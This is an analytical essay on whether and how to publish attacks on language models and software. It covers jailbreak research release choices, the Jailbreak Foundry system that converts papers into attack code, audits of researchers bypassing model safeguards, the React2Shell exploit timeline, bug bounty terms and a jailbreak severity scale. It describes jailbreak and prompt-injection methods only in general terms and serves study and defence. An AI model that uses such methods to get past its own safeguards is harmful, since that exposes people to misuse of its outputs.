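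The next day Stanley summarised both positions. His projects allowed embargoes of up to 90 days. The case against embargoes was that the volume of reports was causing accidental leaks, developers were already pasting embargoed material into public AI services, and publishing would let more of the community help. The case for them was that some vendors promise in their business licences to keep customers' prompts separate, new data takes around six months to reach a public model, and searching with a model takes time and money. Stanley did not go as far as he had first been tempted to. He would keep reminding colleagues to avoid embargoes unless they were necessary, and to take care with public AI services during one.

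ROI AI, a company writing from its sales address, opposed publication most sharply. It argued that public reports put maintainers under time pressure and help attackers. It said that none of its dozen or so reports to one project had drawn a complaint about duplicates, and later added that it would not have reported one serious flaw if it had known the project would publish the report. Bachmeyer suspected that he was debating a marketing program. Even if he was right, maintainers who publish reports immediately risk discouraging some people from reporting flaws, which then stay unfixed.

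Tarreau's practice lies between the two positions. He fixes the flaw and releases the new version quickly, but leaves unneeded details out of the public description of the change. Yves-Alexis Perez, in a message quoted by Greg KH, another kernel developer, pointed out that people who distribute or build on the software can't examine every change, and may miss the one that matters for security if they aren't warned. A vague description hides the flaw from defenders as well as attackers, though an attacker willing to compare the two versions may still find it.

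Alan Coopersmith of Oracle had the impression that other maintainers under similar pressure, including those of the Linux kernel and major internet name servers, agreed with Stanley. Under new documentation for Linux 7.1, developers are to treat AI-assisted findings as public because they "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers" (quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*). Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called private handling of such reports a waste of time, according to a Tom's Hardware article on the kernel's security list.

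One participant in the kernel developers' discussion of the new text, *Documentation*, argued, much as Bostrom did, that a flaw anyone could find has not necessarily been found by many people yet, and that immediate disclosure alerts those who never looked. Dahlman's question about cost is therefore a better basis for a decision than whether a model was involved. Maintainers often won't know the cost, but a second report within days is a good sign that the flaw was cheap to find.

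### Two authors' decisions

Two researchers who tested jailbreaks on leading models withheld their prompts but made different decisions about nearly everything else. Owiredu-Ashley, whose ADVERSA pilot recorded 4 successful jailbreaks in 15 conversations, argued that publishing exact templates could help malicious users more than it would help research. He also withheld the descriptions of two of his five objectives. He did not notify any vendors because the general framings that worked were already in the literature and he claimed no new technical flaw.

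The other researcher, who wrote on the forum LessWrong, built a jailbreak that worked across several kinds of dangerous request. In September 2025, while generating artificial examples of models behaving badly to train monitoring systems, the researcher noticed that the prompt might serve a malicious user. The researcher got it working reliably on one model in two to three hours, and found in about three days of testing that it worked unchanged on three of the four leading models tried. The researcher began reporting it that month to every developer that had a reporting channel, and later published the results with only a high-level description of the jailbreak. The post doesn't show how the parts fit together, and refers to them only by number when analysing which ones matter.

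| Decision | Owiredu-Ashley | LessWrong author |
|---|---|---|
| Working prompts | Withheld, available to researchers on request | Withheld, with a private report for AI companies and government institutes on request |
| Techniques | General framings named | General techniques named, but not their combination |
| Vendors told beforehand | No | Yes, where a channel existed |
| Results for named models | Published | Published |
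| Attack software | Framework released | Jailbreak prompt not released |

Neither author claimed to have invented a new technique, but they disagreed about whether to notify providers. The LessWrong author's reasoning for notifying them seems better. A provider that knows a general method may still not know that a particular combination gets past its current safeguards, and a private report doesn't help attackers. Owiredu-Ashley could reply that providers already receive many reports of familiar methods, but he had only four successes, and reporting them would have taken him very little time.

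His release of the software is harder to reconcile with withholding the prompts. The infrastructure he lists as released includes the model he trained to write attacks, which could supply new prompts after providers had blocked the old ones. Running it takes far more skill and equipment than pasting a prompt (his own experiment used four high-end processors), so the release probably helps fewer people, though it may help them more. It also helps defenders test new models, which they could not do well with four old prompts.

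The LessWrong author acknowledged a remaining risk in naming the most vulnerable models, which gives their developers a reason to improve them but also directs attackers to them. The author also concluded that before releasing software designed to make models misbehave, researchers should ask how much work it would take to turn it into a jailbreak.

### An illustration with dates

The effect of an embargo depends on how long a fix takes, when attackers would find the flaw, and whether working in public speeds up the repair. As an invented example, suppose a vendor needs 30 days to fix a flaw and install the fix everywhere, and attackers would find the flaw on their own after 90 days. Exposure is the number of days on which attackers know about the flaw and users have no fix.

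| Assumption | Publish everything on day 0 | Keep the flaw secret until the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Fix takes 30 days, attackers need 90 | 30 days of exposure | None |
| Attackers already have the flaw | 30 days | 30 days |
| No fix exists | Exposure from day 0 without end | Exposure from day 90 without end |

In general, if a fix takes *T* days in private and *P* days in public, and attackers need *A* days, publication is better only when

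*P* < max(0, *T* − *A*),

where the right-hand side is *T* − *A*, or zero if attackers need longer than the fix. With the figures in the first row it is zero, so publication loses however much it speeds up the work.

Real attackers don't all arrive on day 90. If they are equally likely to find the flaw on any day that it remains unfound, and take 90 days on average, there is a 28 per cent chance that they find it during the 30-day embargo. The expected exposure is then

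*T* − *A*(1 − e^(−*T*/*A*)),

or about 4.5 days, still far less than 30. If a cheap model lets attackers find the flaw in 10 days on average, expected exposure under an embargo rises to 20.5 days. Maintainers who could finish in 15 days by working in public should then do so. This is the situation Bachmeyer had in mind, while Dahlman was describing flaws with a much larger *A*.

Faster repairs also make embargoes safer, though a quick fix that introduces another vulnerability still leaves users exposed. Jeffrey Walton, also on oss-security, passed on Anthropic's suggestions that models can sort reports, remove duplicates and draft patches, but added that a project needs thorough tests to rely on them. Brian May warned that simple patches that look good can hide serious flaws, as one did in Debian's version of the encryption library OpenSSL in 2006.

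In the second row, where attackers already know about the flaw, secrecy can still limit the harm if only a few of them know. If one group knows and publication informs another 49, the exposure rises from 30 group-days to 1,500. The vendor could instead announce that the flaw exists and tell users which feature to switch off. If all users switched it off within two days, the group that already had the exploit could use it only for those two days.

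The third row, where there is no fix, is closest to prompt injection. Secrecy delays the exposure by 90 days but can't prevent it, so its value depends on what people do with the time. Suppose firms need 30 days to restrict what their agents can do, and this contains the damage. If the researcher keeps everything secret, firms don't start until attacks begin, and they may not notice the attacks for months. If the researcher publishes the class and the precaution but withholds the prompt, attackers get a hint. Even if the hint shortens their search from 90 days to 40, firms finish ten days before the attackers do.

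No comparable precaution exists for a jailbreak of a model that people have already downloaded. The developer can't recall the copies, and the people who will receive the scam letters don't know to prepare. Publishing a working template in that case helps defenders least relative to its risk, though the developer could still use a privately shared template to train the next version.

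## What has been measured about the effects of publication

Whether publishing an attack does more harm than good depends partly on how quickly attackers can use it and how much publication speeds up repairs. Researchers have measured some of these effects, though more for ordinary software than for language models.

### From a published paper to working code

A researcher who describes a jailbreak but withholds the code assumes that others will need time and skill to rebuild it. Fang and colleagues in effect tested this assumption with Jailbreak Foundry, a system that used published papers to write the code for the 30 attacks they compared across models. One language model reads a paper and writes a detailed plan, a second writes and tests the program, and a third checks the program against the plan and sends it back if anything is missing. All three were commercial models, from Google,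 Anthropic and OpenAI.

The system took an average of 28.2 minutes per attack, with a range of 3 to 96 minutes. Fang and colleagues then ran each attack on a model that the original paper had tested, matching the original conditions as closely as they could. The success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones.

That average makes the conversion look more exact than it was, because results that were too high and too low cancelled out. Individual attacks ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it. The procedure also favoured high results. The system tried to repair any attack that fell more than 10 points short and kept the new version unless it did worse, but it left attacks that came out too high unchanged.

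For 22 of the 30 attacks, the system could also read the original researchers' code. It rebuilt the other eight from text alone, and those versions did slightly worse than the originals. The averages for the first two groups below are calculated from the individual rates that Fang and colleagues report.

| Attacks | Published success rate | Rate after conversion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 with public code | 81.8% | 83.8% | +2.0 points |
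| 8 from text alone | 90.0% | 85.6% | −4.5 points |
| 5 with public code, which the system read | 77.0% | 86.3% | +9.3 points |
| The same 5, without reading the code | 77.0% | 66.5% | −10.5 points |

The last two rows give a better estimate of what the code adds, because they compare the same attacks. Without the code, two of the five attacks lost only about 5 points, but the one with the longest program lost 48.6. The average loss of about 20 points may exaggerate the value of code, because Fang and colleagues chose some of the five attacks for having converted versions that beat the published rates by the widest margins.

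Withholding code therefore seems to give weak protection against a simple attack and moderate protection against a complicated one. Even the attack that lost the most effectiveness worked about half the time, which is enough for anyone who can try again. But the experiment doesn't show what happens when researchers withhold their prompts, as Owiredu-Ashley did. The planning model had instructions to copy prompts and templates word for word from the papers, including the appendices. A paper that left them out would have given the system much less material.

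The 28-minute figure also excludes the work of building the system, which includes about 2,000 lines of shared code. Fang and colleagues released the system, so others can skip most of that work, but they would still need a good planning model. With the open model Kimi-K2.5 as the planner, the success rate of one complicated attack fell from 100 to 46 per cent, while a simple attack rebuilt from text did about as well as before. The same attacks also did much worse on newer models, so having working code does not guarantee success.

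Models can also help with the earlier step of finding a harmful use for harmless research. In *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models*, Hashemi, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used three jailbroken models to turn 51 published papers into written proposals for misuse. But nobody carried out the proposals, and the models' ratings of them differed widely.

### What researchers release and report

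Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their system could make misuse easier and call for responsible release practices, but they don't specify any. Papers in a neighbouring field often do the same. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) recorded what 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 reported about their ethical risks and precautions. Each paper introduced an agent for penetration testing, the practice of attacking a computer system to find its weaknesses.

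| What the paper reports | Share of the 54 papers |
|---|---|
| Precautions that protect the experiment, such as an isolated network | 91% |
| Recognition that the agent is dual-use | 57% |
| Release of code or attack prompts | 50% |
| Advice for defenders, most of it generic | 31% |
| A bypass of a model's safeguards, with no mention of telling the provider | 17% |
| A concrete countermeasure against misuse | 15% |

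Happe and Cito counted three countermeasures as concrete: reporting a vulnerability or safeguard bypass to those responsible, restricting access to the work for security reasons, and giving defenders advice specific to attacks by language models. Eight papers met this definition, including only seven of the 31 that recognised dual use.

The gap between 57 and 15 per cent depends partly on this strict definition. Another 23 papers released neither code nor prompts but gave no security reason, and some of their authors may have been cautious without saying so. Happe and Cito also made a deliberately generous count, in which they treated every such paper as cautious and accepted generic advice. By that count, 70 per cent of papers had countermeasures. They also counted laboratory precautions as recognition of dual use, which raised recognition to 96 per cent.

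Of the 27 papers that released code or prompts, 70 per cent recognised dual use, compared with 44 per cent of the rest. This may be because deciding to release software makes researchers think about who might use it. But in both groups, 15 per cent of papers reported a concrete countermeasure.

In nine of the papers, the researchers deliberately bypassed a model's safeguards to make their agent work. None of these nine mentions telling the provider, although three other papers report contacting a provider about dangerous capabilities. Happe and Cito suggest that researchers had come to see such bypasses as a routine by-product of their experiments.

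The audit covers only what was reported in the papers, and a researcher may have emailed OpenAI without mentioning it in print. It also leaves out most attack research. Happe and Cito excluded benchmarks, for example, and their definition did not cover papers mainly about jailbreaks. People who publish a jailbreak as their main result may be more likely to notify the provider than people who needed one to get an agent running. Most of the audited papers predate the conference rules introduced for 2026.

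Happe or Cito co-wrote five of the 54 papers, and Happe did the initial coding. They checked it against codes from two language models and reviewed every disagreement. They don't seem to have favoured their own work, since they name one of their early papers as an example of using prompts to suppress refusals. They did not look for evidence that anyone had misused the released agents, so the audit measures researchers' precautions but not any harm that followed publication.

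### React2Shell

What attackers do after a publication is better recorded for ordinary software. React is a widely used library for building web pages. On 3 December 2025 its developers disclosed a flaw, soon nicknamed React2Shell, that let anyone run code on an affected server by sending it a single request. They released a fix the same day. Several people then published exploit code while security companies were recording the attacks.

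The times below come from Datadog's *CVE-2025-55182 (React2Shell)* (2025), Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) and Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief*.

| Date (UTC) | What became public | What the companies observed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December | The flaw and its fix, followed within hours by exploit code that did not work | Cloudflare saw scanning and attempted attacks within hours; Datadog saw scanning from about 22:00 |
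| 4 December | Working exploit code, by 21:30 | Datadog saw sustained activity from about 23:00 |
| 5 December | The discoverer's own exploit code | Datadog saw a surge early in the day; the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed the flaw as exploited at 15:00 |

Datadog also sorted the attempts by the exploit code they used. The early ones used the public code that did not work. When a working version appeared, the traffic switched to it, and later to the discoverer's version. Many of the people making these attempts were evidently copying published code, some without checking that it worked. Shevlane and Dafoe expected people like these to gain most from publication.

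It is less clear how much harm the published code added. Attempted attacks began before any working code was public, and Cloudflare traced some of them to networks it associated with known groups in Asia. The fix was also public, so a skilled attacker could find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of React. The exploit code probably brought in more attackers sooner, but many attacks would have happened without it.

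The traffic figures are also a poor measure of harm. Cloudflare's filters matched 582 million requests between 3 and 11 December, but a match does not mean that a break-in succeeded. Several of the most common software labels on these requests referred to security teams or scanning products, and Datadog also attributed some of its traffic to legitimate security companies. *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from the Japanese incident response centre JPCERT/CC, gives firmer evidence of damage. It describes a case in which several attackers exploited the flaw at about the same time and one result was a defaced website.

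### Other software flaws

React2Shell is a poor guide to the usual effect of exploit code because it became well known for being so widely exploited. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) describes public exploit code and real attacks as only loosely linked. Many flaws with public exploit code are never exploited in a known attack, and many attackers use unpublished code. Among vulnerabilities from Chinese firms in that study, only 0.6 per cent had a detected attack within 90 days of publication, compared with about twice that rate for large firms elsewhere.

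*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) summarises several earlier measurements. In one, Householder and colleagues found public exploit code for 3,164 of 75,807 vulnerability records, or about 4 per cent. The median time until that code appeared was 2 days, while the mean was 91. When exploit code is released, it therefore tends to appear almost at once, but a minority of much later releases pull up the mean. A plan based on the mean would give operators far too much time to install a fix.

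The most direct comparison of attacks before and after disclosure comes from Bilge and Dumitras, also summarised there. They used records from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. These early attacks lasted 312 days on average, and one continued for 30 months. After disclosure, the volume of attacks increased by a factor of up to 100,000.

Both sides of the publication debate can cite this result. Secrecy did not protect the first victims, who had no warning for most of a year on average. Disclosure then exposed many more people who had not yet installed a fix. The figure of 100,000 is the largest increase in attacks rather than a typical one, and successful attacks may not have risen as much. Disclosure also brought a description of the flaw, publicity and often a fix at the same time, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

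### Why attacks on models may differ

A React2Shell exploit works on essentially any server with the flaw, whereas a jailbreak's success depends heavily on the model, so a copied prompt may work less reliably than copied exploit code after either is published. But someone who copies a jailbreak doesn't have to find a vulnerable server first.

Fixes also spread differently. Each React server stayed vulnerable until its operator installed the fix. A published jailbreak template may do harm for a shorter time if the provider of a hosted model blocks it quickly, and for longer if people have downloaded the model.

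Outsiders can also observe attacks on software more easily than jailbreaks of hosted models. Anyone can set up a honeypot, a decoy server that records attempts to break into it. *React2Shell Reflections* (Jones, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity company Darktrace did this for React2Shell and saw activity within two minutes. Securelist's *It didn’t take long* reports that Kaspersky's honeypots registered attempts almost immediately after the exploit code appeared. Jailbreaks of hosted models arrive through ordinary accounts, and usually only the provider has the records. A person who receives a resulting scam letter cannot tell that a model wrote it or which prompt the scammer used.

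### Measured benefits for defenders

In a 2010 study of ordinary software, the economist Ashish Arora and colleagues found that vendors released patches sooner once a flaw had become public. This supports the argument that publication puts pressure on vendors, but a patch protects people only after they install it.

React's developers released the fix together with the announcement, so they did not need that pressure. Cloudflare's filters detected attempts within hours of the disclosure, so its first rules came before any working exploit code was public. The most important early defences therefore depended on information about the flaw, not on a published exploit. Working code later let Datadog confirm that even a new application with default settings was vulnerable, which was useful to operators who hoped their configuration protected them.

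Filters can also do damage. Infosecurity Magazine's *React2Shell Under Active Exploitation by China-Nexus Hackers* reports that changes Cloudflare made to detect React2Shell attacks caused a significant network failure on 5 December. Providers of language models face a similar problem when they rush to block a published jailbreak, though the likely harm is that their models refuse honest requests.

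Douglas McKee, a director at Rapid7, argues in SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world* that security companies can feed published exploit code to a model and get detection rules within seconds. This is plausible for a flaw like React2Shell, where attacks share recognisable features. But he gives no measurements of how many attacks such rules stop, or of how much later the rules would have arrived without the code. His opening example is an attack that he says targeted more than 50 organisations within hours of the exploit's release.

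Published jailbreaks also improve tests. Fang and colleagues say that benchmark maintainers who add new attacks by hand often do so weeks or months after publication. Jailbreak Foundry reduces the programming to about half an hour, so a provider could test a new model against recent attacks before releasing it. Withholding an attack's code can mislead testers who don't know that the rebuilt version is weaker than the original. The attack that lost 48.6 points when the system rebuilt it without the code would have made a model look much safer than it was.

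Fang and colleagues did not measure whether any provider used their results to improve a safeguard, so their work doesn't show that faster testing makes models safer. They left tests of attacks against separate defences to future work. They also warn that a paper or code repository could contain a prompt injection aimed at the models that read it, so anyone who runs such a model should treat published research as untrusted text.

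There is some direct evidence that a few examples of an attack can help a provider block many more. In 2024 Alwin Peng and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, took one example of each of several jailbreak methods, had a model write many similar prompts, and used these to train a filter. The filter cut the success rate of attacks from the same set of methods by a factor of more than 240. For a second set of attacks, which differed more from the examples, the factor was more than 15.

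This is better than blocking one wording at a time, and it makes even a single working prompt valuable to a defender. But a private report would have given the provider the same training material without helping people who copy prompts. The nine papers in Happe and Cito's audit that don't mention telling a provider may therefore be missed opportunities for defence. A small firm that runs a downloaded model and receives no private reports may still depend on a public example, or on a filter that a better-informed developer has trained and shared.

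### Misuse before and after publication

None of these studies compares misuse of a language model before and after someone published an attack on it, which is the most important comparison for the publication debate. Jailbreak Foundry shows how fast a capable team can rebuild an attack, and React2Shell shows that attackers copy public exploit code, but neither shows how many more people misuse a model because a jailbreak is public.

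A provider could attempt such a study by searching its logs for a published template, much as Datadog sorted attacks by their exploit code. It would also need a comparison group, such as similar templates that researchers had reported privately and never published. If weekly attempts with the published template rose from 40 to 400 while attempts with the unpublished ones doubled, the provider would estimate that the published template would have reached about 80 attempts anyway, and would attribute the other 320 or so to publication.

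Even then, the estimate could be too high or too low. A search for the exact template would miss attackers who had reworded it, and would include researchers and curious users who were only testing it. If the provider blocked the template on the day of publication, successful attempts might fall even as interest in the attack rose. The provider would also have to separate the template's effect from that of the news coverage, which could send people looking for other jailbreaks.

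No provider has logs of how people use downloaded models. Researchers could count downloads of a published attack tool or mentions of it on criminal forums, but these counts would measure interest in the attack rather than harm to its victims.

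## Disclosure channels and publication rules

Where a researcher can privately report an attack depends mostly on the class of flaw. If an agent framework passes model output to a shell without checking it, the researcher can tell the framework's maintainers, who obtain a CVE number, release a fix and publish an advisory. But a researcher with a prompt that makes a model write malicious code may not find any reporting form that accepts it.

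OpenAI gave a reason for this difference in 2023, when it opened a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. It excluded the content of prompts and responses because model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs", according to a statement reported by TechTarget. This reason has some merit, since command injection involves a faulty piece of code and a list of affected versions, while a jailbreak is usually one of many wordings that a safeguard misses. But it mainly counts against paying for jailbreaks one by one, and a developer who accepts it could still want to receive reports of them.

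### The route for software flaws

OpenAI publishes its confirmed CVE records with links to advisories, and credits the reporter on request. In its bounty terms of 7 May 2026, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and not to take legal action over good-faith research (safe harbour). Researchers may publish once Anthropic has confirmed the timing in writing, and may report similar flaws to other organisations. They must supply a working demonstration, and only the first person to report a flaw is paid.

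These terms still exclude some dangerous software behaviour. For example, Claude Code has a mode in which it edits files without asking, and other programs on the computer may then execute those files. Anthropic considers this the responsibility of the user who switched the mode on, so it would not count as a vulnerability.

The same terms exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and invented facts. Anthropic asks people to report those by email to a separate address, with enough detail to reproduce the problem.

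### What developers accept

OpenAI and Anthropic each run several programmes with different terms. Two of these programmes require researchers to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

| Programme | What it is for | Highest reward | Can the researcher publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | Software flaws | $172,000 with bonuses | OpenAI publishes an advisory for a confirmed CVE |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Hijacked agents and other abuse, but not jailbreaks | Varies | Under the security bounty's rules, with additions |
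| OpenAI bio bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biology | $50,000 | Not what the NDA covers |
| Anthropic security bounty | Software flaws | Varies | Yes, once Anthropic confirms the timing |
| Anthropic model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biology | $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic cyber jailbreak programme | Jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 for cyberattacks | None | Yes, once the timing is agreed |

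A universal jailbreak is one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), the company shares a set of harmful biological questions with accepted participants and pays according to how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. Anthropic grades the answers with an internal rubric at its sole discretion. Participants may reveal that they took part, but not what they found. Anthropic may indefinitely use, share or publish the data they submit.

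In July, OpenAI turned its biology bounty into a continuing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants need OpenAI's approval and must sign an NDA. The NDA in the April version covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications (OpenAI, 2026).

Jailbreaks are harder to report than other security flaws. The main differences are that researchers must apply before they can submit a jailbreak, only a few subjects qualify, and a successful researcher usually can't publish. The size of the rewards does not explain the difficulty. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that the usual maximum for a critical flaw in a core product is $30,000 before bonuses, which is less than a universal biology jailbreak earns. Larger payments are for exceptional findings.

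OpenAI treats prompt injection more favourably than jailbreaks. Its safety bounty, launched in March (OpenAI, 2026), accepts reports of text that hijacks another person's agent if the attack works at least half the time. This threshold makes reports easier to check but excludes some serious attacks, such as text on a web page that hijacks one agent in ten. If 1,000 people's agents read that page, about 100 people are affected.

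OpenAI will also consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The remediation requirement preserves most of OpenAI's 2023 reasoning. A jailbreak that the company could stop only by retraining a model would probably not qualify.

Other developers accept less. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) all exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. SpaceXAI refers people to an email address instead. Google does, however, accept three of the four categories of prompt attack it defines, and sends violations of its content rules elsewhere, according to the survey of reporting systems in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

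The scam letters that Kang and colleagues produced in 2023 would fall outside every jailbreak programme in the table. Two of the programmes cover biology, and Anthropic's cyber programme tests cybersecurity classifiers from which the company excludes fraud without malware. A researcher who found a jailbreak that produces such letters could still email Anthropic, but would have no published terms on grading or payment.

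### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's cyber programme, the most open of the jailbreak programmes, followed a dispute with the US government. The company gives its account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had stronger safeguards for general use, and only a small group of trusted partners received Mythos 5. Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that demonstrated an exploit. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on both models on 12 June. The controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for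 everyone.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often.

Anthropic argues that the jailbreak was minor. In its tests, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. It also says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong. Their assessment doesn't establish how much the jailbreak would have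 helped an attacker.

Anthropic concluded that developers and governments needed a common way to rate jailbreaks, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It also opened its cyber programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a jailbreak without an NDA, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected vendors. They attribute this openness to outside pressure, because Anthropic kept its biology programme closed even though the risk there is at least as serious. The timing supports this explanation, but Anthropic may also believe that details of a biology jailbreak are more dangerous to release.

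### Rating a jailbreak

The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that Anthropic published runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
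- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The total determines the level, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is always CJS-0. For other jailbreaks, assessors can raise the calculated level, for example if a fix is unlikely soon, but they can't lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today, because any scanner can detect Log4Shell.

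Based on Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak in the Amazon report would also rate at or near the bottom of the scale. The scale therefore incorporates the argument Anthropic made in its own defence. That argument is reasonable, because freely available help adds little to an attacker's abilities, but it works less well for a jailbreak that succeeds on every leading model. If each developer treats its rivals' jailbroken models as existing tools, all of them could record a low capability gain. Assessors could avoid this by comparing the result with what rival models provide when their safeguards hold.

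The last criterion, discoverability, gives a public technique full marks and gives zero to one that takes months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps secret. This reflects the immediate danger, but it also means that publishing a jailbreak can raise its rating. A developer that wants to avoid high ratings would therefore have another reason to ask researchers not to publish.

### Criticism from people who submit reports

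Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to developers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release. Both know the process first-hand, and researchers like them would benefit from clearer channels that pay better.

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Gleave's organisation has personal contacts at several developers, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave say developers still contest the severity of its findings and set their own timetables for fixes. These are individual experiences, but an outsider without such contacts would probably do no better.

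Barton-Cooper and Gleave object most strongly to open-ended NDAs. A researcher who finds that one jailbreak works on models from two companies may not be free to tell the second after submitting it to the first. Developers also grade the reports themselves, and because they advertise how well their safeguards hold up, they have a reason to underrate the reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that companies ignore reports for fear of creating evidence for future lawsuits, but this claim has less support. They cite legal scholars' warnings and a liability bill that OpenAI backed for a time, but no case in which a company ignored a report for this reason.

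They want developers to make four changes now:

- NDAs should cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but let researchers publish a general account after a fix or a set period, and tell governments and other affected vendors.
- Developers should publish their grading rubrics and, ideally, allow appeals to an independent expert.
- Reporting channels should stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm.
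- Vendors should regularly share jailbreaks and repairs with one another.

The first proposal has the strongest case. An NDA can prevent attackers from using a prompt before the developer has blocked it, but that doesn't justify hiding a jailbreak's existence years after the repair. The proposal still keeps full prompts secret, which addresses the possible objection that attackers can build variants from old ones.

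In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive jailbreaks, grade them, notify every affected vendor under a limited embargo, and publish figures on how long repairs take. This would remove much of the conflict of interest in grading. The clearinghouse would also hold the most dangerous working jailbreaks in one place, so it would need very good protection against theft.

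Google says that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" (quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave), so it relies on reporting tools inside its products instead of a disclosure programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The filter that Peng and colleagues trained supports this, as does Anthropic's quick response to the Amazon report. But Google may mean making a model resist jailbreaks in general, which is much harder than blocking known attacks and close variants of them.

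Even if Google is right about repairs, its reporting tools seem inadequate for a serious jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found that a user can mark a single response as unsafe but can't describe the method that produced it, and gets no acknowledgement. A better objection to an open channel is that it might attract too many reports, since open-source maintainers already struggle with reports written with the help of language models. Google could limit the number by accepting only jailbreaks that work across many harmful requests.

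### Sending one report to several organisations

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security agencies and incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports, while eight coordinated with other organisations and nine had a route to public disclosure. OpenAI's form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd had seven fields, while the form for MITRE's ATLAS had 53. Someone who finds a jailbreak that affects four developers may have to work out each developer's rules and report the same problem four times.

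Their answer is FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool that they designed after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. It works roughly as follows:

1. The reporter answers a few questions about the kind of problem, such as whether it has already caused harm.
2. The form shows further fields according to the answers. Developers told the researchers that they need details such as the model's version and whether the person reached it through a website, an API (a connection for other software) or another company's product.
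3. The software produces a standard report that other programs can read.
4. The reporter downloads it or chooses which developers, coordinators and databases should receive it.

Reports can go to CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute that has handled reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave explain that FLARE-AI can pass a report directly into the centre's existing process. CERT/CC contacts the affected vendors, helps them coordinate fixes during an embargo, and then publishes an advisory, so no single vendor can suppress the finding indefinitely.

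Two CERT staff members and a Google employee are among the 18 people who wrote the FLARE-AI paper, a good sign that at least some recipients find the design workable. But CERT/CC can't force a developer to repair a model, so the arrangement depends on developers' cooperation. The centre's methods also suit a jailbreak less well than a software flaw, because an advisory normally lists the version to install, and users of a hosted model have nothing to install.

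### What the security conferences require

Researchers who want to publish at a leading security conference must also satisfy its ethics rules. The table follows Happe and Cito's comparison of the 2026 calls for papers. "If relevant" means a conference imposes the requirement only in some circumstances or encourages it without requiring it.

| Requirement | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P | IEEE EuroS&P | ACM CCS | NDSS | ACM AsiaCCS |
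|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ethics section | Yes | Yes | No | If relevant | If relevant | No |
| Weighing of benefits and harms | Yes | If relevant | Yes | If relevant | Yes | No |
| Mitigations | Yes | If relevant | No | If relevant | If relevant | No |
| Discussion of misuse | If relevant | No | No | If relevant | No | No |
| Coordinated disclosure | If relevant | If relevant | No | If relevant | If relevant | No |

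All six conferences reserve the right to reject papers on ethical grounds. The rules at EuroS&P and AsiaCCS are only a sentence or two long, so authors have little idea what would lead to a rejection. CCS refers authors to the USENIX rules for detail, and NDSS expects them to consider the harm that both the research and its publication could do.

USENIX has the most demanding rules, but even it lets authors list the remaining risks if they have no mitigation. A paper could therefore comply without making anyone safer. The list still helps reviewers, who can ask why the authors did nothing about a risk they had identified.

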